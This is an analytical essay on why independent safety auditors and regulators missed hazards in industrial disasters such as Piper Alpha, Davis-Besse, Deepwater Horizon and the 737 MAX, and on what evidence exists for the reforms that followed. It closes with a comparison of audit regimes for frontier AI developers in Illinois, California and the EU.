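None of the cases fits well with the most popular explanation, which is that reviewers accept a false picture because the organization pays them. Peanut Corporation's plant did about as well with reviewers it had not paid as with those it had. Payment might still explain why the Boeing employees who represented the FAA did not tell the agency about the weaknesses in MCAS.

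Some auditors read documents instead of looking at the hazard. FirstEnergy's auditors praised the cleaning of a reactor head they had not seen. But on Piper Alpha, auditors could have found many of the faults in the paperwork, including unsigned permits and missing evacuation drills. Peanut Corporation's positive salmonella tests were also on paper. Auditors should therefore still read documents, but they should ask for the ones that could contain bad news, such as test results, rather than the ones that describe how the company does its testing.

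Reviewers' dependence on the company for information fits the 737 MAX best. The FAA had no obvious way to learn that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS unless someone at Boeing mentioned it. Some dependence is unavoidable because the people who design a machine usually understand it best. On Piper Alpha, though, Cullen thought an inspector could have found the faults without much help.

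At Davis-Besse, officials thought they needed direct proof of a leak to close the plant, but FirstEnergy did not have to prove that there was no leak. A regulator that closed plants on mere suspicion would close a lot of safe ones, but demanding proof makes little sense when the evidence is available only after a shutdown. A milder version of this problem occurred at Boeing, where engineers dismissed questions about MCAS because the design did not break a requirement.

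A good record clearly reduced scrutiny at Davis-Besse, where green ratings led to fewer inspection hours. It can't explain the weak scrutiny at Piper Alpha, where a rigger had died nine months before the last inspection. There is also little sign that federal inspectors visited Deepwater Horizon less often than other rigs because of its safety award.

Only the last explanation fits every case. Auditors had advised Occidental to change how it ran Piper Alpha's fire pumps, and BP's auditors had reported Deepwater Horizon's overdue maintenance. Regulators can also neglect findings about themselves. In 2004, GAO reported that problems in the NRC's programs had contributed to the Davis-Besse incident and still persisted, although both GAO and the NRC had previously identified them.

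The perfect fit across the five cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five ended in disaster. Large organizations also receive many warnings, so investigators will usually find one that turned out to be right.

Only one of the six explanations fits Piper Alpha, and a seventh fits it better. The Department of Energy had too few inspectors and gave them poor guidance. Reviewers in the other four cases were also short of time or staff. This pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems, because almost every agency would like more staff.

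### Mistakes, deception and knowing acceptance

Reviewers may accept a false picture because they made an honest mistake, because the company deceived them, or despite knowing that the picture was doubtful. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

As far as anyone knows, the NRC inspector and the AIB auditor made honest mistakes. The inspector did not know what rust-colored acid might mean, and the auditor did not think salmonella could survive in peanut butter. They needed better training, and paying them differently would probably not have helped.

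Training is less useful against deception like FirstEnergy's or Peanut Corporation's, because a company can lie to an expert too. Reviewers can protect themselves by collecting evidence that the company does not control, such as their own samples, and governments can punish people who lie. But a ban on false statements might not cover Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an older system, because that description was technically defensible. A duty to report important test results and design changes would be more useful there.

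More information doesn't necessarily help when reviewers already know about the problem. This seems partly true of the NRC's decision to let Davis-Besse keep running. After drafting a shutdown order, the agency's staff wrote that they had enough information to justify operation until February 16, 2002. They reached this view after "considerable deliberation and increased management attention", according to a passage quoted in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critique by the anti-nuclear group NIRS.

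People at the NRC disagreed about the decision long afterward. The agency's Inspector General made five findings about it. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied on behalf of the commissioners that one was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*). Six weeks later, Steven Long, a senior risk analyst at the agency, wrote to Meserve and the other commissioners that he was one of the technical reviewers who had dissented, and that various people had misdescribed how far he disagreed and why (Long (2003), in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency’s Decision*).

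FirstEnergy had deceived the NRC, but NRC staff had also warned the agency. Penalties for lying would address only the deception. To make it harder to knowingly accept a false picture, the NRC could have required a named official to write down the reasons for the decision, and the objections to it, before letting the plant continue operating.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change auditors' behavior comes from Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

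The rules included some good safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its license for inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. People in the industry said that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At such low prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

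Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to have these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

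- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund instead of from the plant.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
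- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare what auditors reported with what a second team measured under both systems. These percentages follow from the study's regression estimates:

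| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%.

The old system was worst at detecting illegal levels of particles in factory smoke. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but back-checks found that 59% were. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors caught only about 12% of the violators (7 ÷ 59). The weak auditors in the earlier hypothetical example did better, catching 20% of dangerous plants.

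The auditors also reported 73% of plants just under the particle limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so many auditors probably made up readings that looked legal.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So they were evidently able to report more accurately when they had a reason to. This makes it fairly clear that auditors knowingly accepted a false picture under the old rules, and suggests that training would have done little to fix the problem.

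Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research center, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. But nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

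The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

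Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but they warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the people doing the back-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

Plants under the new rules got all four parts of the package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the 473 plants into 16 groups of about 30, and results from groups that small would probably have been too noisy to be useful.

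Some of these changes may not work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, auditors would have a reason to be lenient in order to be chosen again. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

There are two hints about the separate effects. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. The researchers did not randomize the timing, however, so something else might have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after back-checks of their work there.

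This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to copy only part of the system. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed price. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian state*.

India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for assigning auditors at random. But companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave payment to later guidelines, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). If factories end up paying their auditors directly,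 the Gujarat results will poorly predict how honest the reports are.

The national system could also produce honest reports that nobody uses. Almost half of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution control boards were vacant in 2025. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of one of the boards, told Mongabay-India that even if auditors report violations, "it's the pollution control authorities that will need to do something about it". Under Gujarat's old system, companies went to court to get rid of the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

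Back-checks work best when a second team can measure the same thing soon afterward. A second team could have checked Piper Alpha's sprinklers just by running the water, but back-checks would have been much less useful on Deepwater Horizon, where the crew misread a pressure test on the evening of the blowout.

### Who is on the audit team

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, both violations of the standard, trapped some of the workers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, mention this case and then investigate what affects the number of violations such auditors report, which can differ even between auditors from the same firm.

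Researchers analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009. The audits covered working conditions such as child labor, wages, hours and fire safety, and found 6.5 violations on average. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories.

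| Difference between audits | Effect on violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male one | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male one | 7% more |

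More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year made less difference. Experience may help auditors find problems but also make them more willing to overlook minor ones. Having someone with a graduate degree on the team had no clear effect, so courses in auditing skills may be more useful than general education. Teams reported slightly more violations on unannounced visits, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

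Who paid had a fairly small effect in the supply-chain audits. This is hard to compare with the result in Gujarat, where the new rules changed much more than who paid. The supply-chain buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably had less power over its auditor than one in Gujarat, which could hire a different auditor.

Each effect is small, but together they would lead an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the factory, to report about 17% fewer violations than a mixed-gender team of newcomers paid by the buyer, if the effects combine as the researchers assumed in their model. Yet managers at several auditing firms said they chose teams mainly by availability, language and minimum training. Some liked to send the same auditors back because they knew the factory and could finish faster, which made the audit cheaper.

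This study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment in two ways. The company did not assign the teams at random, although its methods for choosing them make serious bias less likely. More importantly, nobody rechecked the results, so the researchers could count the violations auditors reported but not those they missed. A team that reports more violations is probably more thorough, but it could also be fussier. The researchers also counted a locked fire exit the same as a missing first-aid kit.

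## Which reforms followed, and did they work?

Governments changed the rules after all five disasters, but there is little good evidence that the changes have prevented accidents. The clearest success, though a narrow one, came after Davis-Besse, when US nuclear plants had to inspect their reactor heads properly. Those inspections have since found cracked nozzles, including at Davis-Besse. Britain made oil companies argue in writing that their platforms were safe, which seems sensible, but its effect is hard to measure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Boeing 737 MAX, while the FAA itself was issuing the final certificate for every new MAX.

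| Disaster | Who checks now | What they check | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | The Health and Safety Executive, instead of the Department of Energy | The operator's safety case, and whether the platform matches it | The operator must show that the platform is acceptably safe |
| Davis-Besse | Plant operators, and NRC inspectors with more training in corrosion | The bare metal of the reactor head, and the nozzles | The operator must look for leaks, but the NRC still decides case by case when to order a shutdown |
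| Deepwater Horizon | A separate safety bureau from 2011 to 2026, then a merged agency; also outside auditors | Well designs, blowout preventers and safety management | The operator must show that it has a working management system |
| Peanut Corporation | The FDA, and companies that buy risky ingredients | Written plans for controlling hazards, and test records | The manufacturer must show that steps such as roasting work |
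| 737 MAX | The FAA, with more control over the Boeing employees who act for it | New safety-critical features, and assumptions about pilots | The manufacturer must disclose dangerous failures and automatic controls |

### Safety cases in the North Sea

Britain accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, according to *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations following the Piper Alpha disaster*, a conference paper by staff of the new regulator and a contractor. Two of the most important were to require a safety case for every platform and to move offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also licensed oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

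Cullen thought that many of the old rules imposed solutions when they should have set objectives. Vielvoye reports that he saw a danger of compliance taking precedence over wider safety. A safety case works differently:

1. The operator identifies the major hazards on its platform, such as a gas fire.
2. It describes its safeguards and how it manages them, including the standards they must meet and how it monitors them.
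3. It argues, with evidence, that the safeguards are good enough.
4. The regulator reviews the argument. Under regulations that took effect in 1993, a platform cannot operate without an accepted safety case, although existing platforms had a transition period.
5. The operator updates the case regularly, and whenever circumstances change significantly.

Operators also audit their own safety management. The regulator reviews a selection of these audits and carries out more if it thinks they are necessary.

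The industry had expected Cullen, for example, to require seabed valves on most pipelines. Instead, he wanted each operator to show that it had adequately protected against the hazards of its pipelines, with or without valves. Under the new system, Occidental would have had to explain in writing how its crew could survive a long gas fire without seabed valves, though a regulator might still have accepted a bad explanation.

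Cullen kept detailed rules for some subjects. Almost immediately after the disaster, before his report, the government had also ordered operators to install emergency shutdown valves on their platforms, or move existing ones as close as possible to the waterline. This makes the effect of safety cases harder to judge, because the valves may have prevented some disasters on their own.

UK waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is fairly weak evidence that the reforms worked. If the chance of such a disaster without the reforms were 4% a year, or about one every 25 years, there would still be about a 26% chance of having none in the 33 years since 1993.

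Leaks are a better measure because there are more of them. Cullen recommended that the regulator keep a database of oil and gas leaks, and the Health and Safety Executive treats the larger ones as possible precursors of a major accident. By its count, these fell under the new regime to a record low of 61 in 2008–09, then rose to 85 the following year. However, UK oil production roughly halved between 1999 and 2009, so there was also less oil to leak. The figures are consistent with safety cases having helped, but they don't show how much.

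According to the conference paper, industry and the regulator had fully met the ten recommendations that required research. That assessment came from people who were partly responsible for doing the work, and it provides very little evidence about whether platforms became safer.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence had recently obtained a safety case for the Nimrod, a document meant to identify that kind of danger.

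*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for more than 30 years. They identified the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started as a hazard, but rated a fire there as improbable. When the manufacturer handed the work over, more than 40% of the hazards were still "open", meaning that it had not yet dealt with them, and the customer did not realize this. The review also found that an independent adviser had supported the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

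Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the crash. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the operators largely write them, since operators know the aircraft and will have to use the documents.

The Health and Safety Executive can refuse an oil company's safety case for a North Sea platform, but no outside regulator could refuse to let the Nimrod fly, because the Ministry of Defence commissioned the aircraft's safety case, oversaw it and operated the aircraft. Even an outside regulator may be too willing to accept a long, professional-looking document, particularly for a platform that has been running for decades. A single bad case cannot show how often this happens. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry in *Frontier AI Auditing*, that future audits of AI companies could become "a checkbox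 exercise".

### Reactor heads after Davis-Besse

Senior managers at the NRC endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations in November 2002, and in March 2003 the agency issued plans for carrying them out. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page describes this process in some detail but does not give the number of recommendations the agency completed. The omission is unfortunate because GAO complained that the NRC had left known problems unfixed.

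The most concrete change was to how plants inspect reactor heads. In February 2003 the NRC ordered plants like Davis-Besse to inspect the bare metal of the head and to test the nozzles for cracks with instruments. The plants most likely to have cracks had to do this at every refueling, so inspectors should find evidence of a leak without anyone having to argue for a shutdown.

Davis-Besse provided a good test of the reforms in 2010. Its replacement reactor head came from an unfinished plant in Michigan and had nozzles made of the same crack-prone alloy. Inspections during a refueling shutdown found cracks in many of the nozzles after only six years of use, and some were leaking. The company repaired them before the acid had seriously damaged the steel, whereas corrosion of the original head had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The company installed another new head in 2011.

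According to NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, many other plants replaced their reactor vessel heads after carrying out the new inspections, and chose alloys that resist cracking better. The better alloys probably matter more in the long run than the inspections, because they leave fewer cracks for inspectors to find.

The NRC's other changes are harder to evaluate. The agency gave inspectors extra training in spotting corrosion and leaks, reorganized how it learns from events at other plants, and changed how it reviews a company's safety culture. It also kept Davis-Besse under additional oversight until 2009 and reviewed 20 third-party assessments of the plant. The NRC says these measures improved safety, but it is describing its own work. Its account also has no information on whether its inspectors now find problems earlier.

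The NRC did not change its approach to urgent shutdowns, so a future dispute about whether a plant can keep running until its next refueling could go much as it did in 2001.

### The agency that Washington split and then merged

Before Deepwater Horizon, a single offshore regulator, MMS, leased out areas for drilling, collected the government's revenue and enforced the safety rules. After the disaster, the Interior Department gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, safety enforcement to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, and revenue collection to a third office. Schuler (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that the aim was to stop one agency from both promoting offshore drilling and policing it.

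Separating the jobs could not solve all of MMS's problems. The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board found that some operators phoned one district office after another until they reached an engineer who would approve their request. During the 2010 suspension of deepwater drilling, one office told an operator to wait for an exception, but the operator got approval from another office. The government eventually told it not to drill. Preventing this requires a shared procedure and records that every office can see, no matter who is in charge of leasing. In 2016 GAO concluded that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

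From November 2011, the government also required operators to have a safety and environmental management system, which is a documented program for analyzing hazards, training workers and controlling changes to equipment. A second rule, in 2013, required accredited outside auditors to lead audits of these systems. Operators must send the audit reports to the regulator, which is an improvement on 2010, when MMS had no part in ModuSpec's audit of Deepwater Horizon. But operators still choose and pay the auditors, as Peanut Corporation did.

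New rules on well control dealt more directly with the causes of the blowout. In October 2010 the government made the kind of pressure test that the Deepwater Horizon crew had misread mandatory, and required operators to have a professional engineer certify their plans for lining and cementing a well. A broader rule in 2016 also required blowout preventers to be able to move a pipe into the path of the cutting blades. The first Trump administration relaxed parts of that rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in 2023.

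The separation of leasing from safety lasted less than 15 years. On April 3, 2026, the Interior Department announced that it would combine the two bureaus in a new Marine Minerals Administration, leaving only revenue collection separate (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*). The merger was complete by mid-July, when *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that Democrats and environmentalists saw it as reversing key reforms. A few days earlier, leading lawmakers had asked for an investigation because they thought the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

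The department argued that one agency would coordinate better and duplicate less work. It promised "no regulatory rollbacks", according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, and an industry association agreed that two agencies administering the same law could cause delays and inconsistencies. The argument has some merit, since the operator who phoned around for approval had benefited from poor coordination. But Congress has ordered 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska, so the new agency will be under pressure to lease quickly while also deciding how strictly to inspect.

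In August 2026 the new agency proposed what it called targeted changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, according to Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*. The Arctic rules are separate from the general rules on well control.

Neither side has much evidence about accidents. The Gulf has had no comparable blowout since 2010, but large blowouts were rare before that too. The government created a separate safety bureau and then abolished it without establishing whether it had made drilling safer.

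### What changed for food companies

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires American food manufacturers to identify the hazards in their products, write down how they control them and have evidence that the controls work. Peanut Corporation would have needed evidence that its roaster killed salmonella. The FDA can see these records, including test results, during an ordinary inspection. It can also order a recall if a company refuses to carry one out.

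The rules also affect companies that buy ingredients. If a buyer relies on its supplier to control a serious hazard, it must normally obtain a yearly audit of the supplier, and the auditor must review the supplier's plan for that hazard. AIB's auditor could hardly have reviewed such a plan at Blakely without asking about roasting. But the buyer may accept an audit that the supplier arranged if a qualified third party conducted it, so the supplier can still choose and pay the auditor.

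The law's program for accredited auditors is stricter. Auditors must follow rules on conflicts of interest and tell the FDA immediately if they find a serious risk to public health. But the program covers only foreign food facilities, so it would not apply to an audit of a peanut plant in Georgia. It mainly serves importers who want faster entry for their products or whose products the FDA considers risky enough to need a certificate.

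The evidence on results is discouraging, though not conclusive. GAO reported in January 2025 that the FDA had missed its legal targets for inspecting food facilities every year since 2018. The recorded rate of salmonella infection in the United States has not clearly fallen since 2008, but this is a poor test of the law because many infections come from poultry, which a different agency regulates. In 2022, Jif peanut butter from a plant subject to the new rules caused 21 recorded illnesses, compared with at least 714 in the Peanut Corporation outbreak. The new rules may have helped keep the 2022 outbreak small, but two outbreaks are too few to tell.

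### The 2020 aircraft certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but put new limits on it:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf. These employees can contact the FAA directly, and the law forbids the company to interfere with their work.
- The FAA cannot delegate its findings on new, safety-critical design features until it has reviewed them itself, including any assumptions about how pilots will respond.
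- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots, and about failures that they think could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The last of these closes the most obvious gap in the old rules, because Boeing would probably now have to disclose the ten-second simulator test.

The law created a panel of experts, who reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the management of its FAA representatives in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate, for instance through decisions about pay. These findings concern one of the causes of the MCAS failure. They don't show whether the FAA would now catch a similar design, and finding that out will require new aircraft that have gone through certification and then flown for years.

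### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 14,830 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The plane landed safely, with eight minor injuries among the 177 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reconstructed events at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). On September 18, 2023, someone removed four bolts and opened the door plug so that a supplier's mechanics could repair rivets. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after the plug was closed, but nobody created the record. Someone closed the plug the next day without putting the bolts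 back. The only worker on the door team with much experience of these plugs was on leave, and no one from the team was on duty when the plug was closed. The NTSB could not establish who opened or closed the plug.

For a short time, an inspector could have seen that bolts were missing. A photograph that workers sent each other on the evening of September 19 shows the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible places. Interior panels covered the plug by the time a Boeing quality inspector signed off the work in that area on September 20. She checked that the steps in the rivet repair had signatures but did not look at the plane.

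This was a production fault. The approved design had bolts that would have held the plug in place if Boeing had built the plane correctly. So the accident is very weak evidence of whether the 2020 law has improved design approval, but much better evidence of how well the FAA oversees Boeing's factories.

The FAA did badly on that test. Boeing's procedure for removing parts had documented compliance problems going back at least ten years. Boeing tried several times to fix them, and the FAA accepted the fixes, but they did not work. In the NTSB's press release about its findings, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the board's chair said that the problems "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

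The FAA audited Boeing's manufacturing more than 50 times a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025), but it had no clear standards for what the audits should cover. It also discarded the records after five years, which would have made it harder for auditors to notice problems that recurred over a longer period.

Boeing's own records could be misleading too. They listed 62 occasions since 2018 when workers had opened or removed a door plug, all with the right paperwork. An auditor would have needed to know how often workers did this without recording it, which the count couldn't show because it included only recorded occasions.

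Boeing's new safety management system did not help either. It was voluntary, had no formal FAA oversight and did not identify the risk in advance. The 2020 law had required the FAA to make such systems compulsory, but the agency did not issue the rule until April 2024, and then gave manufacturers three years to comply. The accident is evidence against Boeing's voluntary system, but it does not show whether a compulsory one would have done better.

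### A more thorough audit

The FAA began a special audit three days after the accident. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a memo by the subcommittee's majority staff, allows a comparison with the agency's ordinary audits:

| | Ordinary audits at Renton | Special audit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Boeing | Usually one to two weeks | About 48 hours |
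| Frequency or length | At least 18 a year | Six weeks |
| Staff | Not stated | About 35, at Renton and a supplier's factory in Kansas |
| Result | The same problems with removing parts persisted for years | 97 alleged violations by Boeing and 21 by the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems |

Most of these alleged violations probably existed before the accident. The special audit was bigger and gave less warning, and the auditors knew that something had gone badly wrong, as the FDA's investigators did at Blakely in 2009. It isn't possible to say which of these differences mattered most.

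The auditors recorded 23 examples of employees who did not follow a process or were not proficient at their work. The FAA then reviewed Boeing's explanations for its violations over the previous three years and found that these failures were the most common cause, so the agency already had evidence of at least part of the pattern. The auditors also learned that some Boeing employees inspected their own work, which the FAA acknowledged looked like a conflict of interest.

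Schedule pressure remained a problem after the audit. In a Boeing survey of about 2,100 manufacturing staff in May 2024, only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. The pressure may have been worse in 2018, when Boeing made as many as 52 MAX planes a month. At the time of the survey, the FAA was limiting production to 38 a month.

The FAA says that it has changed its oversight of Boeing since the accident, as CBS News reported when the NTSB announced its findings.

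### Who signs for a finished plane

Each new plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Boeing employees used to issue these certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA took the job back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. It did not withdraw Boeing's other delegated powers.

The Alaska Airlines plane left the factory in late 2023, while this restriction was in force, so the FAA must have issued its certificate. The agency had no commercial interest in approving the plane, yet it passed it with four bolts missing. Its inspectors could not have seen that the bolts were missing without removing the interior panels. Moving a check from the company to the government helps little if the fault is already hidden when the check takes place.

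According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And 787 Jets Safe*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, FAA officials had tried to return the job to Boeing in August 2023, five months before the accident. The blog says that the Transportation Department's inspector general later found no objective criteria behind the attempt, and that the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections.

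The FAA was more careful the second time. It renewed Boeing's overall delegated authority for three years from June 2025. In September, it announced that it and Boeing would issue airworthiness certificates for some planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" in the two sets of weeks (FAA, 2026). On July 20, 2026, Boeing resumed issuing the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 planes. The FAA says it will continue to inspect and audit production.

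Having Boeing and FAA inspectors alternate weeks is a good idea, because it allows a comparison between similar planes from the same factory. But if the two groups report similar findings, Boeing's inspectors may be as careful as the FAA's, or neither group may be able to find much at the end of the production line. If each group caught only 10% of hidden faults, their findings would look the same and 90% of those faults would leave the factory.

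The FAA also argues that returning the job to Boeing gives FAA inspectors more time to watch the planes being built. The door plug case supports this argument, because an FAA inspector beside the plane on the evening of September 19 would have been much more likely to notice the missing bolts than one who signed the certificate weeks later.

### Which reforms have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for the reactor head inspections because they look for a specific, visible and fairly common fault. Inspectors can find a cracked nozzle whether or not it would ever have caused an accident, so the NRC did not need to wait for another near miss to learn whether the new method worked.

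Safety cases have indirect support, because data on leaks suggest that something improved offshore. The 2020 aviation law has changed how Boeing manages the employees who act for the FAA, but its effect on design approval has not yet had a real test. The food law and the offshore audits have given regulators better information, which I expect has some value, but nobody has shown that it prevents outbreaks or blowouts. The evidence is weakest for the reorganization of the offshore agencies.

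Only one of these reforms, the alternating weeks at Boeing, came with a plan for measuring its effect. The FAA could have made those weeks a proper test by removing the interior panels from a few finished planes in each group and counting the faults that both sets of inspectors had missed.

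## Who checks frontier AI developers, and against what standard?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028. California has written rules for AI auditors but does not make any developer hire one. A White House accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. The European Commission has the strongest powers, because it can test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. Developers covered by the Illinois law will choose and pay their own auditors. These auditors will mainly check whether each company followed its own safety rules, so a company with weak rules could pass.

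| | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | The standard | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Everything "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | The state's requirements, including that the developer follow its own safety framework | The Attorney General, who can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
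| California, from 2028 and 2029 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Whatever the developer agrees to show | State law and industry standards | Mainly the developer, which receives the report |
| European Union, since August 2026 | The Commission | Documents and the model itself, including source code | The EU's rules for general-purpose models | The Commission, which can fine the developer or have the model withdrawn |

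### Yearly audits in Illinois

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but without a yearly audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework, which is a set of rules on how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them. The framework has to cover ten topics, such as the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The audit works like this:

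1. The developer hires an auditor with experience in AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
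4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.
5. If the developer has broken the law, including by not following its own framework, the Attorney General can sue.

The rule on fees prevents only the most obvious conflict of interest, because the auditor may still want the company to hire it again next year. Unlike Gujarat's old rules for pollution auditors, the law does not limit how many years in a row a firm can audit the same company. It also does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

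Auditors' access is better than it was in most of the industrial cases. AIB's auditor never saw Peanut Corporation's salmonella results, whereas an auditor under Illinois law would have a strong claim to see a developer's test results. But the law doesn't name anyone to settle disputes about what is "reasonably necessary". Restricting notes is understandable because some of this material would be very valuable to thieves, but it will make it harder for auditors to support their findings later.

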